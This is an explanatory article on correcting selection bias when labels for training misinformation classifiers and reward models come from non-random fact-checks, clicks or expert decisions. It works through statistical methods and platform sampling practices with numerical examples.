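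The estimate is correct if either the guesses or the selection probabilities are right, which is why statisticians call it doubly robust. In the example where fact-checkers ignored truth, the evaluator was wrong about 20% of obscure speakers' claims, and fact-checkers labeled 1% of them. The formula then gives these results:

| Guessed error rate | Assumed selection probability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
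| 8% (wrong) | 1% (right) | 20% |
| 20% (right) | 2% (wrong) | 20% |
| 8% (wrong) | 2% (wrong) | 14% |

This protects against a badly fitted model but not against selection that depends on whether a claim is true, because both halves of the method assume that labels are missing at random. In the archive where fact-checkers favored false claims, a model trained on prominent speakers' checked claims would predict that 57% are false. That prediction matches the average for the checked claims, so the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 57%.

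### Modeling the editor's hunch

Heckman's method, which he developed for wages, allows selection to depend on something the dataset doesn't record. It uses two equations. For a desk that rates how inaccurate claims are, they would be

a claim is checked if a(z) + u > 0

rating = b(x) + e

Here z is everything recorded that affects selection, x is everything recorded that affects the rating, and u and e are unrecorded influences. An editor's hunch that a claim is wrong raises u, and if the hunch is usually right, claims with a high u will tend to have a high e too. Heckman's usual assumption is that u and e follow a joint normal distribution, the two-dimensional version of the bell curve. Among checked claims, it then follows that

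average rating = b(x) + k × λ

The number λ depends only on the chance of selection. It is about 0.2 when that chance is 90%, 0.8 when it is 50%, and 2.7 when it is 1%. The analyst estimates each item's chance of selection, calculates λ from it, and adds λ to the second equation as an extra variable. Fitting that equation to the data gives an estimate of λ's coefficient, k, which is zero if the hidden influences on selection are unrelated to the rating.

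To estimate k reliably, the analyst needs a factor that affects whether a claim gets checked but not whether it is true. Without one, λ varies only with the properties already in the rating equation, and the analyst must rely on the exact shape of the bell curve to separate the effect of selection from the effects of those properties.

A newsroom's staffing might serve as this factor. Suppose a desk rates inaccuracy from 0 to 100. On short-staffed days it checks 10% of claims, and their average rating is 60. On fully staffed days it checks 30%, and the average is 51. The lower average suggests that editors start with the worst claims and reach more ordinary ones when they have time. λ is 1.75 on short-staffed days and 1.16 on fully staffed days. Dividing the 9-point drop in the average rating by the drop of about 0.6 in λ gives a k of about 15. Subtracting k × λ from either average gives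 about 33.5 as the average for all claims, checked and unchecked.

That number depends heavily on assuming a bell curve. On fully staffed days the desk still skips 70% of claims. If we assume nothing about the skipped claims, the average for all claims could be anywhere from 15 to 85.

Staffing would also have to be unrelated to the claims. Newsrooms may bring in extra people before an election, when politicians make different kinds of claims. The job cuts that followed Meta's withdrawal from American fact-checking wouldn't work, because ending the program also changed which claims fact-checkers had a reason to check. Unexpected sick leave, or a rota fixed months in advance, would be better. Even then, a short-staffed desk might investigate less thoroughly and reach different verdicts on the same claims, which would violate the requirement that staffing not affect verdicts.

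The method also faces a practical obstacle, because the first equation needs data on claims the desk didn't check and a public archive contains only the ones it did. A desk that logged every claim it considered could try the method, and the log would be useful even if the method failed.

### Using differences between editors

The editor on duty can play the same role as staffing, as long as the desk assigns claims to editors at random. Chen, Li and Mao prove that, with such an instrumental variable and under an additional condition,

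P(false | x) = Cov(D × Y, Z | x) / Cov(D, Z | x)

where D is 1 if the desk checked the claim, Y is 1 if it is false, and Z identifies the editor. Cov, the covariance, measures how two quantities vary together. With only two editors, the formula divides the extra false claims that the lenient editor finds by the extra claims he checks. If a strict editor checks 10% of her claims and finds 6% of them to be false, and a lenient one checks 30% and finds 12%, the estimate is 6 / 20, or 30%. (Here the 6% and 12% are shares of all the claims each editor received.)

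The additional condition is that editors' unrecorded impressions of a claim cannot be related both to how much editors differ in their willingness to check it and to how likely it is to be false. The condition would hold if suspicion about a claim raised every editor's chance of checking it by the same amount. It would probably fail if some editors checked claims only on strong suspicion while others also checked them on weak suspicion.

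If the condition fails, the team's method uses a range for each probability and trains a classifier to perform as well as possible in the worst case within those ranges. In the loan experiment, this method's advantage over uncorrected training grew as the hidden factor became more influential. The method did better than the exact formula even when the formula's condition held, perhaps because dividing one estimated covariance by another gives unstable results.

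In another simulation, with three categories and a violated condition, the team added random errors to the intermediate estimates. As these errors grew from moderate to large, accuracy fell from 56% to 44% with the exact formula but only from 59% to 53% with the ranges.

### When only the positives are marked

Positive-unlabeled learning tries to recover the positives that curators overlooked in datasets such as FactCheck.org's choices of check-worthy sentences.

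Wright and Augenstein build on a method published by Charles Elkan and Keith Noto in 2008. It assumes that every marked item really is positive, and that the marked positives are a random draw from all positives. If so, one constant, c, connects the chance that an item is marked to the chance that it is positive:

P(positive | x) = P(marked | x) / c

A developer can estimate c, the share of positives that curators marked, by training an ordinary classifier to predict which items are marked and averaging its scores on known positives. The estimate is reliable only if the text clearly shows which items are positive. Otherwise the estimate will be too low, and the method will find too many positives.

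Suppose c is 25% and a sentence has a 20% chance of being marked. Its chance of being check-worthy is then 80%. If the sentence is unmarked, that chance falls to 75%. Training uses two copies of the unmarked sentence, one labeled check-worthy with a weight of 0.75 and the other labeled not check-worthy with a weight of 0.25.

Wright and Augenstein added a step that ranks the unmarked items by these weights and fully converts the highest-ranked ones to positives, until the share of positives in the dataset matches the estimated true share. They tested their version with BERT on three tasks, running each model 15 times.

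The first task was to predict which statements on Wikipedia need a citation, using statements that already had one as the marked positives. The average F1 score, which is higher when a model finds more of the positives and raises fewer false alarms, rose from 81.0 with ordinary training to 81.4 with Elkan and Noto's method and 81.8 with the extra step. These gains are smaller than the typical variation between runs.

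The second task was to detect rumors in 5,802 tweets about five news events. Both versions raised F1 from 65.0 to 66.6. Training first on Wikipedia, with Elkan and Noto's method at both stages, raised it to 67.2. With the extra step, the model found 65.3% of the rumors instead of 60.8%, and the share of flagged tweets that were rumors fell only from 69.9% to 68.1%.

The method made results worse on political speeches. The team used 2,602 statements from seven speeches that fact-checking organizations had marked. Mean average precision, which is high when a model ranks marked statements near the top, fell from 33.0 with ordinary training to 18.8 with Elkan and Noto's method and 26.7 with the extra step.

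Wright and Augenstein suggest that fact-checkers may be interested only in certain kinds of claims, such as those most likely to be false. If so, the statements they mark are not a random sample of the check-worthy ones. Wright and Augenstein had justified assuming a random sample by arguing that individual annotators' preferences would even out when combined. That is plausible when the preferences are unrelated, but fact-checking desks share many of their criteria, so combining their choices reinforces the preferences they share.

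The test may also have been unfair to the method. It penalized models for ranking any unmarked statement highly, even though two experts considered many such statements check-worthy. The fall from 33.0 to 18.8 shows that the method became worse at predicting fact-checkers' choices, but it may not have become that much worse at finding claims worth checking.

A misinformation classifier could run into the same problem if a developer treats published "false" verdicts as the marked positives and every other claim as unmarked. In the archive of prominent and obscure speakers, 6% of prominent speakers' claims have a "false" verdict, compared with 0.1% of obscure speakers' claims. Fact-checkers caught 128 of the 1,000 false claims, so c is 12.8%. Even if the developer knew this figure, the method would produce estimates that 47% of prominent speakers' claims are false and only 0.8% of obscure speakers'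 claims are. The true figure for both is 10%. Weighting the same archive had the opposite result, with every claim by an obscure speaker counted as false.

### Learning from clicks and copies

Chatbot companies have a lot of similar data. A user who copies an answer probably liked it, but most people who like an answer never copy it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* that the chance of copying also depends on the kind of request. People often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy part of a casual conversation, so copied answers are not a random sample of the answers people liked.

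Their method, ImplicitRM, sorts answers into four hidden groups, according to whether the user liked the answer and whether the user was inclined to act on it:

| | Inclined to act | Not inclined to act |
|---|---|---|
| Liked the answer | Copies it | Doesn't copy it |
| Disliked the answer | Doesn't copy it | Doesn't copy it |

Only one group produces a copy, so an uncopied answer could belong to any of the other three. Let r be the reward model's estimate that the user liked the answer, and t a second model's estimate that the user was inclined to act. If the two are independent given the text, then

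P(liked | not copied) = r × (1 − t) / (1 − r × t)

Suppose a user has a 60% chance of liking an answer (r). In casual conversation, users might copy only 20% of the answers they like (t), so an uncopied answer still has a 55% chance of being one the user liked. For a factual question with a t of 90%, that chance is only 13%. Training treats the uncopied conversational answer as 55% liked and 45% disliked, updates the models that estimate r and t, recalculates the probabilities, and repeats.

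Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three datasets with ratings for every answer. They simulated copying, hid the remaining ratings during training, and then scored the reward models against the full ratings using R², the share of the variation in ratings that a model accounts for. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that gives every answer the average rating scores 0.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
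|---|---|---|---|
| Treat uncopied answers as disliked | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Doubly robust estimation | 0.103 | 0.231 | 0.501 |
| A positive-unlabeled method from 2017 | 0.279 | 0.467 | 0.647 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

Weighting alone did worse than no correction on HelpSteer and only slightly better on the other two datasets. Doubly robust estimation did worse than no correction on two of the three. Neither method was designed for data without clear negatives, so both still treated uncopied answers as disliked. ImplicitRM had the highest R² on every dataset. Removing either the part that handles hidden positives or the part that handles unequal copying lowered its R² on all three.

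The team also trained chatbots with some of these reward models. On HarmBench, which tests how chatbots respond to harmful requests, one chatbot's safety score rose from 0.84 with the uncorrected reward model to 0.93 with ImplicitRM. Another language model classified the answers as safe or unsafe.

These results don't show how well the method would work on real clicks. The simulation made a user's inclination to act depend on the answer's rating, not on the kind of request, so it didn't reproduce the difference between factual and conversational requests that motivated the method. Making action depend on the rating also conflicts with the method's assumption that liking and acting are independent given the text.

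A more basic problem is that copying data reveal only the product of r and t. If users copy 12% of some kind of answer, they might like 60% of those answers and be inclined to act 20% of the time, or like 20% and be inclined to act 60% of the time. Both would produce the same records. Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased if the estimated probabilities of the four groups are correct, but copying data alone can't establish that those estimates are correct. A short survey asking some users whether they liked answers they hadn't copied could separate r from t.

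ImplicitRM also assumes that users copy only answers they approve of, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. If a user copied a ridiculous answer to show it to friends, the reward model would learn to treat that answer as a good one.

### Treating agreement as a label

Some missing labels may not need a statistical correction because the experts who skipped those cases knew the answer. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, use this idea to fill gaps where nobody ever observed an outcome. They first train a model to predict what experts decide. Where it predicts a decision with at least 95% confidence, they take that decision as the label, and elsewhere they use the observed outcome:

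label = experts' decision, if experts consistently agree

label = observed outcome, otherwise

Usually only one expert handled each case, so a confident prediction might reflect one person's habits. The method therefore estimates how much the prediction would change if each expert's past decisions counted slightly more. It accepts the decision as a label only if no single expert or small group has too much influence over the prediction.

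The team tested the method in simulations based on emergency-room records, with 20 imaginary experts deciding which patients needed priority. A model trained only on who was later hospitalized had an AUC of 0.796 at identifying patients who needed priority. Adding the experts' consistent decisions raised it to about 0.86, even when the experts made many mistakes about other patients. Every patient had a known outcome, so the gain came from the experts' knowledge of needs that hospitalization doesn't capture rather than from filling in missing outcomes.

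When every simulated expert refused priority to all women, AUC fell from 0.795 to 0.602 because the method learned the shared prejudice as if it were expertise. De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that records of experts' decisions can't show whether agreement comes from knowledge or from a common error. They suggest checking whether the method sharply changes how often the model selects each group. The change was very large in this simulation, but such a change can also be a legitimate correction.

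On real calls to the Allegheny County hotline, the method did better than the original model at identifying cases where investigators confirmed the allegations or offered the family services, and about as well at predicting which children would be removed from home. The team could measure this only for calls that workers chose to investigate, so the results don't show how well the method worked on the others.

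This method is a poor fit for fact-checking. A call worker who rejects a referral has judged the child to be at low risk, so the rejection at least resembles a label. An editor who skips a claim may think it is true, trivial, impossible to check or too obscure to matter. Every editor might skip the post about fluoride because it has only forty readers, and their agreement would not be evidence of whether the post is true. Editors could make their agreement more useful by recording why they rejected each claim. Claims that several editors had independently skipped as obviously true could then reasonably serve as true examples.

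### Letting the model fill in its own gaps

A model can also supply the missing labels. Chang and Wiens developed such a method for medical datasets that record untested patients as healthy. It first trains a model on tested patients and uses its estimated risk for each untested patient as a pseudo-label, a provisional label that training can revise. A separate model estimates each patient's chance of being tested. The method then retrains the first model on all patients, updates the pseudo-labels, and repeats until they settle.

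For an untested patient with pseudo-label q, predicted risk r and testing probability t, the retraining step minimizes

L(q, r) − q × log(1 − r × t)

The first term, L, is a standard measure of how far the prediction is from the pseudo-label. The second lowers the predicted risk, more strongly for patients whom doctors would probably have tested. This counteracts unequal testing, which makes a group that doctors rarely test look healthier than it is.

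In simulations and in a sepsis task based on hospital records, Chang and Wiens found that their method reduced differences in performance between groups while ranking patients about as well as other methods. They assume that the recorded symptoms explain who is ill, and that a trait such as sex affects testing but has no further effect on illness. If doctors decide whom to test using information the records omit, the first model will be wrong about untested patients and its pseudo-labels will repeat the error.

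The method also can't learn about patients with no chance of a test. When t is zero, the second term disappears, and nothing corrects the model's first guess. In the archive of speakers, a model trained on the checked claims would first label all 7,992 unchecked claims by obscure speakers as false. Retraining on these pseudo-labels would only make it more confident, because they all came from the same eight verdicts.

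## Which new labels close a gap?

If an archive has no true claims by obscure speakers, no correction can supply them, so closing that gap takes new labels. An evaluator can scan far more posts than any person can, but it mostly finds items that resemble the ones people have already labeled. Using it to choose what to label can therefore add thousands of new labels without covering its blind spot.

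### When the evaluator chooses what people check

Fact-checkers already use software to find claims, and Full Fact's tools are especially good at finding repeats of claims it has already checked. Meta gave its fact-checking partners a list of posts ranked partly by popularity and user flags, but some fact-checkers complained that they couldn't tell how it combined these signals. *Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness* (Liu, Gwizdka and Lease, 2024) describes a prototype that scores claims on whether they are verifiable, likely false, likely harmful and of public interest. Sixteen professional fact-checkers tried it and could adjust the weight of each score. If a desk relied heavily on the "likely false" score, it would mostly check claims that a model had already rated likely false, and its verdicts might then become training data for the next model.

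YouTube's *Report March 2026* (2026) describes a similar cycle in content moderation. Models find videos that resemble ones YouTube has removed, moderators review these videos, and the models learn from the moderators' decisions. A harmful video unlike any earlier one could escape this cycle, although YouTube also has staff who watch the news, social media and user reports for new trends.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) proved in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that such a cycle can badly distort where police are sent. In their model, an officer visits one of two neighborhoods each day, chosen at random in proportion to the crimes recorded there so far. Any crime the officer discovers is added to the record. Suppose a visit reveals a crime 10% of the time in neighborhood A and 11% of the time in B. A fair system would send the officer to A on about 48% of days, but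 in the model A's share of visits eventually falls to zero.

Crimes that residents report reduce this effect, because they enter the record no matter where the officer goes. By the team's formula, A would get 46% of visits if reports and the officer's discoveries had equal weight, 38% if reports had a tenth of the total weight, and 9% if they had a hundredth. Readers' tips could reduce the same effect at a fact-checking desk.

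The loop arises because the system counts crimes found rather than crimes found per visit. A desk that recorded every claim it examined, including the true ones, could calculate how often claims on each topic are false and would be less likely to create the same loop. A desk that drops investigations when it finds nothing false keeps a record much like the officer's.

### Which communities benefit

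Letting a model guide fact-checkers may also help some groups more than others. Neumann and Wolczynski (2023), in *Does AI-Assisted Fact-Checking Disproportionately Benefit Majority Groups Online?*, simulated this on a real network of Twitter followers, using a majority community with about 75% of the users, a minority community, and a small community of experts. Simulated users shared claims about two topics, one that mattered more to the majority and one that mattered more to the minority. Reading false claims worsened a user's understanding of a topic.

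Halfway through each run, some users labeled a sample of claims as worth checking or not. A model learned to predict these labels from how each claim had spread. Fact-checkers then checked the claims the model ranked highest, and any they found false disappeared from the network. Neumann and Wolczynski measured how much this improved users' understanding compared with no fact-checking, giving more weight to the topics that mattered to each user.

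The table shows average benefits over ten runs. The first two rows compare ways to choose the training claims, and the last two compare ways to use the model's ranking.

| Choice | All users | Majority | Minority | Majority's benefit divided by minority's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on the most viral claims overall | 0.021 | 0.024 | 0.018 | 1.33 |
| Train on the most viral claims in each community | 0.034 | 0.041 | 0.022 | 1.86 |
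| Check the top-ranked claims | 0.030 | 0.035 | 0.018 | 1.94 |
| Check the top-ranked claims on each topic | 0.025 | 0.029 | 0.022 | 1.32 |

Taking training claims equally from each community helped everyone but widened the gap between majority and minority. One possible reason is that the final ranking also depended on a claim's predicted audience, so a better model may mainly have found more false claims with large audiences. Dividing the checks between topics narrowed the gap but reduced the total benefit by about a sixth. Both changes raised the minority's benefit by 0.004, so the better choice depends on whether we care more about the gap or about how well each group does.

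Neumann and Wolczynski say their results can help rank the options but don't predict the size of real effects. In their simulation, fact-checkers always knew a claim's topic and could remove every copy of a false claim. The paper's rule for how users label claims seems reversed, since it makes the people who understand a topic least the most likely to flag misinformation about it. Training on the experts' labels gave the largest benefit, which suggests that the mistake is in the description rather than the simulation, but the discrepancy is still a reason for caution. The study also didn't test whether the resulting verdicts would train a better misinformation classifier.

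### Four ways to spend a labeling budget

In a simple random sample, every item has the same chance of getting a label. In the earlier example, prominent speakers make 2,000 claims and obscure speakers make 8,000. A simple random sample of 200 would contain about 40 claims by prominent speakers and 160 by obscure ones, enough for a rough estimate of how often each group is wrong.

A stratified random sample fixes the number of items from each group in advance, which is useful when a group is small. Greene and colleagues found that PolitiFact concentrates on a few famous members of Congress. They suggest also checking a random sample of members, stratified by state and seniority. Fact-checkers would also need to choose each member's statements at random, or they could still pick the ones that look false.

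Stratifying can also make an overall estimate more precise. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) gives the example of a policy that has 50% support in a tenth of the population and 5% in the rest. A simple random sample of 200 people gives a margin of error of 4.1 percentage points for overall support. Sampling 40 people from the small group and 160 from the large one, then weighting the groups by their true sizes, reduces the margin to 3.4 points.

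Uncertainty sampling labels the items the evaluator is least sure about. This can refine an evaluator efficiently, but it fails when the evaluator is confidently wrong. The model in the speakers example gives every claim by a prominent speaker a 57% chance of being false and every claim by an obscure speaker a 100% chance, so uncertainty sampling would spend the entire budget on claims by prominent speakers.

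In adversarial collection, people try to find or write items that the evaluator gets wrong. Trying a few ordinary true claims from an unknown account would quickly expose the model's mistake. But a collection of successful attacks doesn't show how often an error occurs in use, and it can only contain errors that somebody thought to look for.

In the speakers example, the best way to use 200 labels to close the gap is to label a random sample of claims by obscure speakers. About 20 would be false, so the estimated share of false claims among these speakers would fall from the archive's 100% to 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 14%.

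The developer should count each of the 200 random claims as representing 40 of the 8,000, rather than simply adding the new labels to the old ones. Combining the new labels with the eight false claims already in the archive would give an estimate of 13%. If the archive had grown for a hundred months and contained 800 false claims by obscure speakers, the combined estimate would be 82%. The estimate of 57% for prominent speakers would still be wrong, and correcting it would require a random sample of their claims too.

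### Stretching a small human sample with machine labels

Language models can label thousands of claims cheaply, but their mistakes don't average out. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) points out that a small set of human labels alone gives an imprecise estimate, while machine labels alone give a biased one.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of that name, combines the two. In its simplest form,

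estimate = average machine label for all items + average of (human label − machine label) for a random sample

Suppose a language model labels all 8,000 claims by obscure speakers and marks 13% of them false. Among the 200 claims that people also checked, the model marks 25 false (12.5%), while people found 20 false (10%). The model's rate is 2.5 points too high in this sample, and subtracting that from 13% gives a corrected estimate of 10.5%.

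The estimate is also more precise. If the model's 25 flags include 16 of the 20 false claims and 9 of the 180 true ones, the margin of error is 3.5 points, compared with 4.2 for the human labels alone. Matching that precision without the model would take about 280 human labels.

A poor model can make the estimate less precise than human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by multiplying the machine labels in both parts of the formula by a number that is close to 0 when the model is of little use. For the same 200 human labels, the margins of error would be:

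| False claims the model flags | True claims the model flags | Simplest form | With the best multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 1.6 points | 1.6 points |
| 80% | 5% | 3.5 points | 3.0 points |
| 50% | 20% | 6.4 points | 4.1 points |

Without human labels, the model's blind spot would bias the result. An analyst who treated the 8,000 machine labels as correct would report that 13% of claims are false, with a margin of error of less than one percentage point. The true figure, 10%, is well outside that range, and adding more machine labels would only narrow the range around the wrong number.

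With a random human sample to correct it, even a terrible model doesn't bias the estimate. The evaluator that calls every obscure speaker's claim false would estimate that 100% of those claims are false. If people labeling the sample found this 90 points too high, the corrected estimate would be 10%, which is no more precise than an estimate from the human labels alone.

However, the sample that people label has to be random. If it came from the archive, where every claim by an obscure speaker is false, a model that flags 80% of false claims would seem to underestimate their share by 20 points. Correcting for this would raise the model's estimate from 13% to 33%, which is further from the truth.

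Prediction-powered inference estimates averages, such as an evaluator's error rate. It doesn't show which individual machine labels are wrong, so a developer can't use it to correct them for training. It also treats the human labels as correct. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) concludes that expert ratings remain the standard for assessments that involve values, such as whether an answer about mental health is safe.

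### How platforms sample what people see

Large platforms have taken random samples for years, mainly to measure how much content breaks their rules. Facebook (2019) defined prevalence as the share of all content views that go to violating content, which it estimates by labeling a sample of those views. YouTube's violative view rate is a similar measure for videos.

In an assessment Google commissioned, Barnett describes how YouTube sampled thousands of views a day. A classifier sorted videos into four risk levels, and videos without a score formed a fifth group. YouTube sampled the riskier groups more heavily, and trained people reviewed the sampled videos. Each day, YouTube adjusted the sample sizes using violation rates from the previous 90 days, so it would sample a supposedly safe group more if violations there increased. Barnett considered the method sound but didn't evaluate the classifier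 or the quality of the reviews.

Pinterest uses a language model as its main labeler. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes a system that has run daily for more than a year. Posts with more views and higher risk scores are more likely to enter the sample, but every viewed post has some chance of being selected. Inverse-probability weighting then corrects for the uneven sampling. Violations were 6 to 11 times as common in these samples as in samples drawn by views alone.

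An evaluator can safely guide the choice of labels this way, because its mistakes make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. When Dobi and colleagues made the risk scores much less informative in a simulation, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true rate, while the confidence interval became up to 63% wider. Relying too heavily on the scores also widened the interval, which was almost three times as wide in one extreme setting as in a moderate one.

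The labels still have to be accurate. If one view in a thousand goes to violating content, a labeler that wrongly flags one harmless item in a thousand will produce about as many false detections as real ones. Pinterest therefore has people check a random subset of the same sample. If the estimate changes enough to trigger an alert, experts also review the flagged posts that affect it most.

Meta still publishes prevalence figures in 2026, now twice a year. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), violating nudity or sexual content fell from 0.10–0.11% of Facebook views in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes the drop to language models that helped it enforce its rules. But Meta had said in March, in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), that AI tools would also help measure prevalence in its next reports, so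 part of the drop could come from the new measurement.

Changes in labeling can affect these figures. In the March report, the same measure rose on Instagram from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta attributes the apparent rise to changes in how it trains reviewers and organizes their work.

It is less clear whether YouTube still publishes its violative view rate, the share of views that go to videos that break its rules, as of 2026. Google's *Transparency Report* shows the rate falling from 0.63–0.72% in late 2017 to 0.08–0.09% in late 2024. Google's log of reporting changes, *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, records a slight increase after YouTube tightened its rules on online gambling in early 2025. Google has since published removal counts for the second half of 2025, but these don't show the violative view rate for that period.

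These programs show that companies can afford regular random samples, but their labels wouldn't close the gap in a misinformation classifier. Many false claims break no platform rule, and reviewers often have to investigate a claim to know it is false, whereas they can usually recognize nudity on sight. The programs also sample views, which suits measuring what users encounter but would almost never pick up the fluoride post, because only forty people read it. A developer whose evaluator judges every post needs to sample posts instead.

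### When nobody can supply the label

Some claims in a random sample will have no clear answer. If nobody can establish what happened at a private meeting, "not enough evidence" is the correct label. When dataset builders delete inconclusive verdicts, they remove the examples from which an evaluator could learn to abstain.

Developers often make an evaluator abstain when its confidence is low. This fails in the speakers example, as uncertainty sampling does, because the model is completely confident about obscure speakers. A safer rule would also make the evaluator abstain on any kind of claim for which it has few randomly chosen labels. Abstaining can make accuracy look better by removing hard cases, so developers should report how often the evaluator abstains along with its accuracy.

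Experts may also disagree about a claim even when they have the same evidence. Meta sometimes has two people review an item and a third settle any disagreement, which produces a single label but hides the dispute. If two of three experts call a claim misleading, a developer can instead train the evaluator to give it a 67% chance of being misleading. Disagreement can also reveal a problem with the instructions. When Pinterest's experts find a case unclear because the policy is ambiguous, the company uses that case to clarify the policy.

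An evaluator can also refer a claim to a person, but few platforms could have someone investigate all 8,000 claims by obscure speakers. A platform could instead refer a random share of these claims and record the chance of referral. The resulting verdicts would help close the gap, whereas verdicts on only the most suspicious claims would continue the same loop.

### Is random checking a waste of effort?

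Fact-checkers have good reasons to object to random checking. Full Fact can't write about every incorrect claim it sees, so random checks would take time away from claims with wider reach. In the speakers example, 200 random checks of obscure speakers' claims would find about 20 false claims, most of them with small audiences, while 200 checks of prominent speakers' claims chosen in the usual way would find about 114. Publishing the random checks could also draw attention to claims that hardly anyone had seen.

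This is a strong argument against choosing most fact-checks at random, but a much weaker one against a small random sample used to test or train an evaluator. Those verdicts don't have to be published as articles, so they need not publicize obscure claims. The imaginary desk labels 218 claims a month, so 200 random checks a year would add about 8% to its workload. True and trivial claims are also useful in such a sample because the archive lacks them.

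Each claim could still be expensive to check. A remark about bus fares may take a few minutes, but a rumor about a local official could take days and remain unresolved. Pinterest reports that machine labeling costs about 95% less than human review, but its labelers only have to judge whether content breaks a written rule, not investigate whether a claim is true.

A platform that uses an evaluator on millions of posts has more reason to pay for these checks than a newsroom does. But a newsroom that uses a model to suggest which claims to check also needs to check some at random, or it may never learn what the model is missing.
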